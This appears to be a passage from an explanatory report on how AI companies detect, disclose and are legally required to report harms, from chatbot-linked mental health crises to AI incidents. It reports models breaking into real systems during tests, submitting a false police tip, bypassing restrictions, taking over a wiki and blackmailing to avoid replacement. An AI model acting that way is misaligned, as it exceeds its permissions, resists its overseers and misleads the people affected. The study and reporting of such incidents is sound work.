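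Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe nearly 50 people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. OpenAI had not seen the scale of the problem because its investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for distress.

These conversations were harder to mock than the cereal café because they were private. Many also became dangerous only gradually, so a screenshot of any single message might look harmless. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes users who drift into delusion over days or weeks, and others who lose sleep or withdraw from friends even though the chatbot never writes anything obviously unsafe.

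In August, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which flattered less and challenged delusions more. That was over four months after the March update, whereas OpenAI rolled back HH after three days. Part of the difference is technical, since a company can undo a recent update in a day, while teaching a model to respond well to delusions takes new training and advice from clinicians. But OpenAI could start that work only once it knew about the problem.

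Some of OpenAI's customers also pushed in the other direction, complaining that GPT-5 was cold, and the company soon gave paying users access to GPT-4o again. In October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. In its announcement, the company gave low use as a reason, with only 0.1% of users still choosing the model each day, and did not mention harm (OpenAI, 2026). Altman had said earlier that the model was "causing some users harm that they really didn't want", according to The Decoder.

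In the six-step account of reputation, customers who discover a harm turn away from the company. But in this case, some of the people most at risk were probably among those most attached to the product.

### How many users show signs of a crisis

In October 2025 OpenAI published its first estimates of how many people were in difficulty, in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). Hill and Valentino-DeVries put ChatGPT's audience at 800 million people a week, which gives the following numbers:

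| Possible sign in a given week | Share of users | People |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The groups overlap, so the numbers can't be added. The numbers also depend on software that looks for rare signs in a very large number of conversations. If it wrongly flagged one user in 2,000 for psychosis or mania, 400,000 of the 560,000 users counted would be mistakes.

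More importantly, the figures don't show how many crises ChatGPT caused. They correspond to the 10,500 total cases in the example at the start of this section, not the 500 extra ones. Among 800 million users, hundreds of thousands would be seriously ill in any week even if ChatGPT had no effect on them.

Only OpenAI could have made these estimates, because only OpenAI had the conversations. It made them after the press coverage and the Raine lawsuit, then used the same definitions to train the model. It reported that the new version gave 65% to 80% fewer unsatisfactory responses on these subjects. It also added emotional reliance to the standard tests for future models. Outside pressure therefore led to real improvement, but too late for the people harmed that spring.

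However, OpenAI doesn't have its users' medical records, and the people who do can't see the conversations. Aarhus University's *New research* describes a search of the records of nearly 54,000 Danish psychiatric patients for words such as "ChatGPT". In 38 patients, chatbot use seemed to have worsened the illness, most often by strengthening delusions. The researchers stress that they did not prove a causal link, and chatbots may have helped some other patients, for instance to understand their symptoms. The number of worrying notes rose over time, partly because staff had become more aware of chatbots. The true total could be much higher, since doctors can only record what patients mention.

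An incident database recorded the slow harm when the study became news. OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026) covers all the patients in a single entry, and its AI-generated summary makes a stronger claim about cause and effect than the researchers did. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review from August 2026, concluded that the evidence so far cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

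In autumn 2024 OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) recruited 981 people for an experiment in which they were to use ChatGPT every day for a month. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. But participants chose how long to chat, so loneliness may have led to heavy use instead of the other way round. The study was also far too small to detect a rare effect such as psychosis.

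### Lost skill, borrowed judgment and public information

For several other slow harms, researchers have measured an early effect but not the damage that people fear will follow.

The clearest measurement of lost skill comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths in the bowel. In examinations carried out without the AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before it was introduced and 22.4% afterwards.

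If lost skill explains the whole difference, then in six more patients in every hundred, doctors missed a growth they would once have found. A few of those patients might develop cancer years later, and none could trace it to the AI, because it was not used in their examinations. But the study was not a randomised experiment, so changes in the patients or in the doctors' workload could also explain some of the fall. Trials have generally found that doctors detect more growths while using the AI, so whether patients are worse off overall depends on how often doctors work without it. The claim that other professions will lose their skills in the same way is still a forecast.

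Some users also let chatbots make personal decisions for them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used an AI model to examine 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. About one in 1,300 had a severe potential to distort the user's picture of reality, for example by confirming a conspiracy theory. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 77,000 of them. Users rated conversations with this kind of potential higher than others, so a model trained on ratings alone would tend to produce more of them, as OpenAI found with HH. The study measured what the conversations could lead to, and could seldom show what users did afterwards.

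Damage to public information has an even longer chain of causes. For *Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears in the results*, the Pew Research Center tracked the web browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. Participants clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of searches that showed an AI summary and 15% of those that didn't. Some of this gap may be because summaries appear for simple questions that need no further reading.

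The fear is that websites will lose visitors and then advertising income, that news outlets will employ fewer reporters, and that the public will end up knowing less. Each step is plausible, and the Turkish outlets that lost their traffic from Google show how serious the early steps can be. But nobody has measured the last step, and each reader's share of the loss would be small. That leaves no single person able to hold the company to account, and Allmendinger and colleagues suggest this is why company filings covered the risk type of only 2% of social system harms.

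### What AI companies choose to study

Companies have the usage data that would help to find these effects, so it matters what they research. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, a Social Science Research Council study, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) examined 9,439 papers on generative AI from five leading AI companies and six US universities, dating from January 2020 to March 2025. They searched titles and abstracts for words such as "misinformation" or "addictive", which are linked to risks that arise once people are using a product. Only 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' matched.

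The table shows some of the counts. Strauss and colleagues divided credit for each paper among its authors' institutions, so the totals are smaller than the number of papers they collected.

| Subject | Company papers | University papers | Company papers per 100 university papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All generative AI | 1,527 | 3,578 | 43 |
| Accuracy, including invented facts | 24 | 28 | 86 |
| Persuasion, flattery and addictive design | 6 | 16 | 38 |
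| Misinformation | 8 | 53 | 15 |

Companies published relatively often on accuracy, which paying customers notice, and relatively rarely on misinformation, which mostly harms other people. This is what we would expect if companies were protecting their reputations, although the counts are small and companies have other reasons to want accurate models. They published about as much on persuasion and flattery as their overall output would suggest, but that was six papers in five years. According to Strauss and colleagues, no paper in either group covered addiction or the relationships people form with chatbots.

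The keyword search probably missed some work. OpenAI and MIT published their study of emotional dependence in March 2025, the last month of the sample. The count also leaves out companies' unpublished research, and it ends before the GPT-4o episode, after which OpenAI and Anthropic both published relevant findings. The universities' low figure suggests that incentives are only part of the explanation. Academics have no product to protect, but they can't study users' conversations without access to them.

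### Are these harms as serious as people fear?

Reporters can expose a statistical harm if they have the data. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica obtained the risk scores that a commercial program had given to more than 7,000 people arrested in one Florida county, and checked who was charged with new crimes over the next two years. Among those not charged, the program had rated 45% of black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23% of white defendants. The company behind the program disputed the analysis, arguing that a given score was equally accurate for both groups. Because the scores and criminal records were available under public records law, ProPublica could find a pattern that no single defendant could have discovered. Public records law does not apply to conversations with ChatGPT.

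Reporters were also ahead of doctors in documenting delusions linked to chatbots. As late as June 2026, Shah and Morrin noted in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* that most accounts of the problem had come from the news media. Reporters collected individual stories that were dramatic enough to publish. This works when some victims suffer an extreme and recognisable version of the harm, but it would not work for a small rise in ordinary depression.

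Some feared harms may turn out to be small. Before the 2024 elections, many people expected AI-generated fakes to mislead voters on a large scale. Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 known examples from those elections and found that half were not meant to deceive anyone. Most of the deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without AI. The sample included only fakes that somebody had noticed, so it provides little evidence about a gradual loss of trust, but it does not support the more alarming forecasts.

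People have long had delusions about the technology around them, such as believing that a television is sending them secret messages. *AI psychosis is not a new threat* compares the recent cases with these earlier delusions. On this view, chatbots may change what some people are deluded about without making more people ill. The main objection is that a chatbot, unlike a television, can agree with a person's delusion.

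A product's benefits may also outweigh a real harm. Vioxx caused about half as many serious stomach problems as naproxen, which mattered to patients who needed a painkiller every day. A chatbot that triggered 500 breakdowns a year among ten million users might prevent 700 others by keeping lonely people company or persuading them to see a doctor. There would then be 200 fewer breakdowns a year, and a company would be wrong to withdraw the product, though it should still try to prevent the 500. But the people whose breakdowns it prevented would be as hard to identify as the people it harmed. A company that defends its chatbot on these grounds needs the same usage data and comparison group as its critics.

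## Failures inside the company and the cost of admitting them

A company that looks for harm among its users may find some and then have to decide whether to tell anyone. When OpenAI published estimates of how many users were in crisis in October 2025, the headlines were about people discussing suicide with ChatGPT. Rival chatbots presumably had such users too, but their developers had published no estimates that reporters could quote.

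Fear of bad press can reduce safety. Suppose two companies' models are equally faulty, and each test has a 1% chance of uncovering a serious fault. A company that runs 1,000 tests should expect to find ten faults, while a company that runs 100 should expect only one. If both publish all their results, the more careful company looks ten times worse. It can avoid this by testing less or by keeping the results to itself.

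### What buyers can conclude from silence

In theory, buyers can give companies a reason to disclose harm by assuming the worst about those that don't. The economist Sanford Grossman made this argument in 1981. Suppose 100 companies each know how much harm their product does, and the figures are spread evenly from $0 to $90 per unit sold. If nobody publishes a figure, buyers assume the average, $45. Companies below $45 then gain by publishing theirs. Buyers now know that the remaining companies' products do between $45 and $90 of harm and assume $67.50, so companies below that level publish too. This process, called unravelling, continues until only the worst company has nothing to gain by publishing.

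Unravelling works only if buyers know that every company has a figure to publish. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, drop that assumption. In their model a company has to pay to learn how harmful its product is, and buyers cannot see whether it has paid. A silent company may be hiding a bad result, or it may have no result at all. Buyers therefore assume a mixture:

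E(h|N) = q × E(h) + (1 − q) × E(h | h ≥ E(h|N))

Here E(h|N) is the harm buyers expect from a silent company's product, q is the chance that a silent company has not tested, and E(h) is the average harm across all products. The last term is the average harm of products whose makers tested them and got a result too bad to publish.

If 75 of the 100 companies test, buyers end up assuming that a silent company's product does $60 of harm. The 50 tested companies with figures below $60 publish them. The other 25 tested companies stay silent, and their products do $75 of harm on average. The 25 untested companies are also silent, and their products do $45 on average, so the average for all silent companies is $60, which matches what buyers assume. A company that knows its product does $85 of harm can therefore stay silent and sell it as if it did $60. The table shows how the result changes with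 the number of companies that test.

| Companies that test | Test and publish | Test and stay silent | Harm buyers assume from silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 20 | 16 | $50 |
| 75 | 50 | 25 | $60 |
| 96 | 80 | 16 | $75 |
| 100 | 100 | 0 | $90 |

Withholding a test result does the least damage to a company's reputation when few companies run the test. If nearly every AI developer publishes its score, customers will wonder about the one that doesn't. But when a harm is newly recognised, most developers may not have looked for it. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy in April 2025, so an outsider could not have inferred anything from the missing score.

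An honest company that hasn't tested would like to prove that it hasn't, since buyers suspect it of hiding something. But no auditor can certify that a company doesn't know something. Polinsky and Shavell think a government could come closer to establishing this, because it can make people testify under oath.

Real buyers are also less suspicious than the model assumes. Daughety and Reinganum find in *Products Liability, Signaling and Disclosure* that even a small share of buyers who always assume a product is safe weakens the incentive to disclose. When a product harms only third parties, buyers have little reason to penalise silence.

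### Why a duty to disclose can reduce testing

One remedy is to make companies publish whatever they find. Polinsky and Shavell agree that this is better for buyers if companies go on testing as before, but they argue that companies would test less. Companies could no longer hide bad results, and buyers would take silence to mean that a company hadn't tested, so they would assume its product was average.

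Suppose a company loses $1 million in profit for each extra dollar of harm that buyers expect. If disclosure is not required and 75 companies test, a test has a two-thirds chance of a result below $60. Such results average $30, so publishing one raises profit by an average of $30 million compared with silence. If the result is above $60, the company says nothing and loses nothing. The test is therefore worth $20 million.

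With a duty to disclose, buyers assume $45 if the company hasn't tested. A test is then as likely to lower the company's profit as to raise it, and the average gain is zero. A company that would have paid $10 million for the test would now rather not run it. In the full model, the test still has some value because the company can adjust its price to the result, but it is always worth less than without the duty.

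Whether a duty to disclose benefits the public overall depends on the case. It reveals bad results that companies would have hidden, but some good results are never found because companies don't run the tests. Polinsky and Shavell could not find a simple rule for when one effect outweighs the other. They show that if demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, a company under this duty gets only half of a test's value to society, so it will skip some tests worth running.

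Liability changes the answer only if it is strict, meaning the company pays for all the harm its product does, however careful it was. Buyers then expect full compensation and have no reason to care about the risk, so a duty to disclose does not affect sales. If the company pays only when it was careless, the original problem remains.

Companies in the model choose their level of care before they learn the risk, so the model leaves out the best reason to test, which is to fix what the test finds. An AI developer can retrain a system before release, and it would look for faults that annoy customers whatever the disclosure rule. OpenAI lost a planned release because of its tests of GPT-6.1 Astra, but it probably also avoided a scandal. The model's result applies better to harms that a company has no commercial reason to fix, such as a small rise in breakdowns among its users.

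Polinsky and Shavell also note that a duty to disclose would clearly be desirable if the government could require the right tests too. Regulators rarely know enough to specify them all. For example, US rules made bicycle manufacturers test their brakes with a 150-pound rider, but not with a heavier rider.

### The words General Motors told staff to avoid

Companies can also learn of a danger and describe it in words that make it sound harmless. In May 2014 General Motors (GM) signed a consent order with the US road safety regulator over a faulty ignition switch in the Chevrolet Cobalt and other small cars. A heavy key ring or a knock from the driver's knee could turn the switch while the car was moving, cutting the engine and power steering and disabling the airbags. GM admitted that it had not reported the defect within five working days, as the law required, and paid $35 million, then the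 largest penalty the regulator could impose.

Documents released with the order included a 2008 GM training presentation that listed 69 words and phrases to avoid in written reports. Some were lurid, such as "deathtrap" and "rolling sarcophagus", but the list also included "defect" and "safety". Staff were to write that something "does not perform to design" instead of calling it a defect. GM advised them to imagine how they would react if a newspaper or television station reported their words.

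A company has good reason to discourage exaggeration, because a careless joke in an engineer's email can mislead a jury. But a manager with hundreds of reports to read needs words like "defect" and "safety" to know which to read first.

GM's board commissioned an investigation from the lawyer Anton Valukas, whose 2014 report traces the delay. Engineers knew by 2005 that the cars were stalling on the road, but they classed this as a customer convenience issue. They considered several repairs and rejected them, partly because of the cost. In 2005 reporters also described Cobalts that cut out when a knee touched the key, and GM replied that drivers could still control the car. It began recalling the cars only in February 2014, and eventually recalled 2.6 million for the fault. GM's compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths.

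The list of words was probably not the main cause, since engineers had misjudged the fault three years before the presentation. Valukas found that they did not realise the switch also disabled the airbags. In 2006 an engineer approved a stronger switch without changing the part number, so colleagues who later investigated the crashes could not work out why newer cars were safer. But the same caution about written records may also have slowed their investigation. Some employees told Valukas that they took no notes at safety meetings because they believed GM's lawyers didn't want any.

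An engineer outside GM eventually explained the pattern. The family of Brooke Melton, who died in a Cobalt in 2010, had sued the company, and the engineer, working for their lawyer, took apart an old switch and a new one and saw the difference.

### How Cruise answered the wrong story

Press coverage influenced Cruise, GM's self-driving car subsidiary, in a different way. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car also hit the pedestrian and stopped, then dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet as it tried to pull over.

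Some early reports implied that the Cruise car had caused the accident. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that the company's leaders had fixated on correcting this. They showed reporters a video in which the other driver hit the pedestrian first, but it ended before the Cruise car dragged the pedestrian. After the leaders learned of the dragging, they did not correct what they had told the press.

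More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise met regulators the next day. Cruise tried to play officials the full video without describing what it showed, but a poor internet connection probably kept some of them from seeing it clearly. Quinn Emanuel attributed the failure largely to poor judgement and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, and did not conclude that Cruise's leaders had set out to deceive the officials.

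On 24 October California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because it found that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise stopped driverless trips across the country, its chief executive resigned, and it cut about a quarter of its staff. In September 2024 Cruise agreed in a consent order to pay the federal road safety regulator $1.5 million for crash reports that left out the dragging. GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis that December.

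Cruise would have done better to admit the dragging at once, even if it cared only about its image. Suppose an admission costs a company $20 million in lost trust, and being caught hiding the failure costs $120 million. Hiding the failure then costs less on average only if the chance of being caught is below one in six. Cruise's chance was far higher, because the car had filmed the crash and several authorities were investigating.

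### When only the company knows

The same calculation gives an AI company a reason to stay silent when a failure happens internally. Outsiders can't see a company's internal use of its models, including unreleased ones, so the chance of being caught depends mostly on whether an employee speaks out. A confidential reporting scheme could raise that chance.

The July 2026 break-in began in one of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests but reached another company, Hugging Face. Hugging Face had its own records and security staff and could have published the story itself, so OpenAI had little chance of keeping it quiet.

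By the end of the month Anthropic had disclosed similar failures of its own. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that several models, including Mythos 5, gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic found the cases by searching the records of more than 141,000 test runs.

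That search missed some records. In August, while preparing material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, Anthropic found a fourth incident, which dated from January. A company that never searched would have had nothing to announce, and one that stopped after the first search would have announced only three.

Anthropic also disclosed on 9 October that Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, had been inventing example tasks and carrying them out on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and filled in the tip form. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone in the area who matched the description, although the page contained no description. The model's standing instructions forbade logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they "did not rule out form submissions", according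 to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

Other models had exploited software flaws on outside servers or bypassed restrictions to reach data that a site charged for. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic described most of the behaviour as "persistence", in which Claude works around an obstacle instead of stopping. Anthropic said it was changing its training to make this less likely. It also switched off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would catch such behaviour.

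The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October. They then found it in their records, marked as spam, and confirmed that no investigator had received it. Like Hugging Face, they had been affected by a failure, but they had no way to recognise it. If Anthropic had said nothing, the failure would almost certainly never have become public.

When Anthropic told Philadelphia police that its AI model had sent them a fake murder tip, a day of headlines followed. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) led with the police's criticism that the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip was "unacceptable". Anthropic actually called the police 81 days after the tip. It is not clear how much of that time Anthropic took to notice the tip and how much it then waited before reporting it. Slow detection would point to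 weak monitoring, and a long wait to report would point to reluctance.

Anthropic may also have had legal reasons to disclose the incident. It told each government agency involved and briefed the White House, and an incident known to several agencies is unlikely to stay private. It also filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October, less than three weeks after the disclosure, which made hiding a material risk more dangerous than usual. Either pressure could explain the timing without any special commitment to candour. The disclosure was still unusual, because companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues matched to filings.

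### What an outside reviewer found in the private version

Even a candid company chooses which details to publish. In August 2026 Anthropic published a long report on the risks from its models, with some passages removed. According to a security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its safety classifiers and raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

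METR read the private version of Anthropic's Risk Report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned models was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

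Anthropic could have blocked this review or cut any part of it. It cut nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues say they changed none of their conclusions during the company's checks. So Anthropic withheld the examples but let METR publish the unwelcome conclusion it drew from them. Readers learned that the monitoring was weaker than it had appeared, though they couldn't judge by how much.

A second review had a similar result. Anthropic's report also assessed the risk that models would speed up AI research faster than people could manage. METR examined the private version of the report and other internal data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), and again agreed that catastrophic risk was low. But METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold by mid-July.

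Companies can have reasons besides embarrassment to withhold evidence. For a related study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable for a company worried about a race, but the removals also protect a commercial advantage.

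Outsiders are then much like the buyers in Polinsky and Shavell's model. They can't tell whether a missing passage would have been dangerous to publish or merely embarrassing, so a company could remove an embarrassing passage and readers might assume it was dangerous. A reviewer who has seen everything can reduce this uncertainty. METR had the right to say that Anthropic had removed material and whether METR's findings depended on it, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

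This works only as far as the reviewer is independent. A reviewer who wants to be invited back may soften its criticism, so a company that can veto a review may never need to. METR's criticisms suggest that it did not hold back much, but a less established reviewer might.

### Have candid companies paid for it?

Disclosing a failure that nobody else could have discovered can also earn a company trust, because it gives outsiders a reason to believe the company when it reports good news. It is unclear whether the company gains more from that trust than it loses from the bad headlines.

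Anthropic has publicly reported failures in its own models more often than most AI companies. In May 2025 it reported that Claude Opus 4 would sometimes try to blackmail an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being replaced. Much of the coverage treated this as a danger peculiar to Claude. The following month Anthropic published results for 16 models from several developers. In one version of the scenario, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail 96% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta did so 80% of the time. The early bad press had focused on Anthropic, which had tested for the behavior and reported it, although its rivals' models had the same fault.

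Later headlines were just as harsh. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* said an Anthropic paper had revealed an AI "hiding dangerous intent 70% of the time". The November 2025 paper was about an experimental model that Anthropic was studying to learn how such behaviour arises.

Anthropic's candour seems to have driven few customers away. The company said that its annualised revenue rose from about $1 billion at the start of 2025 to more than $5 billion by August, a period that includes the blackmail story. Demand for its coding tools probably explains most of the growth, so these figures don't show that candour attracted customers. The faults Anthropic described appeared in artificial tests, and a business that used Claude to write software had no reason to think its own work would suffer.

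Anthropic has also kept publishing such findings. Its follow-up to the blackmail research described agents that altered records, hid a change to a program, or coached a person to act on their behalf. After the July incidents, it released a full transcript in which Mythos 5 kept attacking a system even when researchers made it clearer that the system was real. Anthropic would probably have become more guarded if its earlier honesty had hurt it badly.

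Specialists give Anthropic partial credit. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the company for taking bold stands despite substantial harm to itself and for a relatively strong safety culture, but considers that culture inadequate. Such readers matter out of proportion to their number because they include many of the researchers Anthropic wants to hire.

So candour seems to have hurt the company mostly in headlines and helped it mostly with recruits and specialists. This evidence comes from a single company that built its image on safety. A developer without that image would get the same headlines and might get less of the benefit. The evidence also covers only mild outcomes, and nobody knows how customers would respond to a company that volunteered proof of serious harm to them.

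Readers could reward candour more reliably if companies published how many test runs they had searched for incidents. Three incidents in 141,000 runs, for example, is a rate of about one in 47,000. If a rival reports no incidents without giving the number of runs, readers can't tell whether it searched a million or none.

### Safety research that stays private

Companies also have to decide whether to publish research on problems they have studied but not yet experienced. Some people in AI safety suspect them of withholding such research to avoid bad publicity. Doing so would hurt others, because outside researchers would repeat work a company had already done, and rivals would release models with faults that the company knew how to find.

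In the clearest reported example, Google DeepMind introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, according to an April 2025 Financial Times article by Melissa Heikkilä and Stephen Morris. Former researchers told them that the company had become especially wary of papers that might help competitors or make Gemini look less capable or less safe than rival models. These two worries are hard to separate, since a paper that shows a weakness in Gemini also gives competitors something to advertise.

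Most unpublished safety research probably stays unpublished for ordinary reasons. Writing a paper takes weeks that a team could spend on the next problem, and many results are too small to be worth it. Some results would be dangerous to publish, such as a reliable way to get past a model's safeguards. As with the passages Anthropic removed, these innocent reasons make it hard for outsiders to tell when a company is withholding something to protect its reputation.

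Companies may also keep safety knowledge secret because it is valuable. Hauke Sandhaus and colleagues (2025) interviewed people at self-driving car companies about why the companies rarely share crash data, and found that the companies saw what they learned from crashes as a competitive advantage. AI developers have less reason to see safety knowledge this way as long as customers can't compare how safe their models are. If customers could, companies would compete harder on safety and might share less of what they knew about it.

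One compromise is to tell competitors but not the public. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, has an agreement that lets them share information about vulnerabilities and threats. An executive who would reject an embarrassing paper might approve a private warning, and the other companies could then fix the same fault. But customers would not learn which company had found the fault in its own model, or how long that model had been on sale.

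## Legal duties that cover what the press misses

A law can make a company report a failure that no journalist has heard of, or pay for harm that didn't drive customers away. Reporting rules mainly help with the early steps between a failure and a more careful release, when someone has to notice the failure and trace it to a company. Lawsuits and fines can substitute for the fifth step, because they cost the company money even if nobody trusts it less.

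### What companies must report

Four reporting duties matter most for AI developers in December 2026:

| Law | Who reports | To whom | How fast | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | National authorities or the EU's AI Office | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for the most urgent cases | In practice, not before December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | AI Office | "Without undue delay" | Yes, with fines possible since August 2026 |
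| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Yes, since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | From January 2027 |

None of these duties requires a company to tell the public about an incident. Allmendinger and colleagues point out that in the EU, the reports go to authorities. California exempts such reports from its public records law and will publish only an anonymized yearly summary, starting in 2027.

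The European Commission's *Article 73* covers systems such as those that screen job applicants or decide who gets a loan. Its two-day reporting limit applies to disruption of critical infrastructure and to breaches that affect people in several countries. A company may send an incomplete report first and add the details later.

In July 2026 the European Union postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because technical standards and national regulators were not ready. The rules will apply from December 2027 to uses such as hiring, and from August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices. Holistic AI's *Article 113*, which sets out the amended dates, shows no delay for Article 73. Article 73 therefore formally applies already, but it probably covers no systems yet.

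The delay also rewards companies for launching early. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that systems on sale before the new dates must meet the high-risk rules only if someone substantially modifies them. As of June, only nine of the 27 member states had fully designated the authorities that will oversee the Act, according to Forkast.

Once Article 73 takes effect, it could reveal some harms that the press would miss. The serious incidents it covers include breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, as well as death, serious injury and serious damage to property. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) gives the example of a hiring program that excludes people because of their ethnicity. The rejected applicants might never learn that a program was involved, but its developer would have to report the fault after discovering it.

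Statistical harm would still go unreported, because the draft covers harm only if it would probably not have happened without the AI system, much like the test in an ordinary civil court. The Act also does not normally treat general chatbots or news rankings as high-risk, so a loss of traffic like the one Turkish news sites suffered would go unreported even in the EU.

California's SB 53 covers rarer and more extreme events. Developers must report harm from a catastrophic risk, roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. They must also report deaths and injuries that result from the theft or loss of control of a model, and cases in which a model deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. The law probably wouldn't require them to report a false murder tip or a suicide after months of conversation with a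 chatbot.

SB 53 does more to address failures inside a company. Large developers must regularly send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, and the law protects staff who assess such risks if they report a danger. But the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is small for a company worth hundreds of billions. New York will allow up to $3 million for repeat violations.

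### The German wiki

The EU's duty on general-purpose models has already been tested. In May 2026, thousands of OpenAI's agents allegedly ignored instructions and took control of a German wiki, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). Reuters reported that OpenAI's leaders knew for weeks before saying anything publicly. On 7 September, three days after the story broke, the Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report from the company.

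OpenAI may not have had to file a serious incident report. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) notes that nobody died, critical infrastructure kept running and the wiki had been dormant. The EU's voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI signed, sets reporting deadlines but none for this kind of event (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*). Under the code, a report "is not an admission of wrongdoing", which makes filing less risky. Neither the Commission nor OpenAI has said when the report arrived, so we can't tell whether the law or news coverage prompted it.

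In another case, known as "RubyGems", OpenAI filed no formal report. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with the company, but the Act isn't entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to require a report.

By October the AI Office was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked other companies, but lawyers disagreed about whether the AI Act applied (Constantin, 2026, in *'AI must remain under human direction'*). They may disagree because the Act exempts testing before release, and several of these failures began in tests.

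Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission has since asked both companies how many incidents there were, where the EU was affected and what they have changed. A reporter could ask the same questions, but the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. The Commission still depends heavily on what companies tell it. An open letter that Uuk describes urged the EU to build the capacity to check companies' claims, because the most demanding duties rest on their own declarations.

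### Learning from failures or punishing them

A regulator that fines companies for their failures gives them a reason to hide future ones. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) compared incident reporting in nine US industries and found that systems rarely achieve both safety learning and accountability. Safety lessons come most easily from voluntary, confidential reports to a body that cannot punish anyone, while accountability usually requires mandatory reports to a regulator with the power to punish.

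The choice matters most for near misses, which are far more common than disasters and rarely make the news. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported incidents harmed nobody and fewer than 1% caused major harm.

Aviation has the best-known system for collecting them. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others can report mistakes to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs because it does not regulate airlines. NASA removes the names, and the aviation regulator generally cannot use the reports to punish anyone. A pilot who reports an accidental violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty for it. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975 and has revealed hazards that other sources missed.

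US railways copied the idea, also with NASA in charge, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined. Some of them later left because they thought it was ineffective.

Wei and Heim doubt that AI companies would be more willing than the railways. The companies compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical details. Some of aviation's other voluntary programmes rely on labour unions, which AI companies almost entirely lack. Close ties between companies and the government could also make regulators too friendly.

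Still, if an engineer could report a failure like the false murder tip to a body like NASA without naming the company, rivals could check whether their own models did the same. This would help outsiders notice failures but deliberately keep them from tracing those failures to a company, so it would protect people only if companies acted on what they learned.

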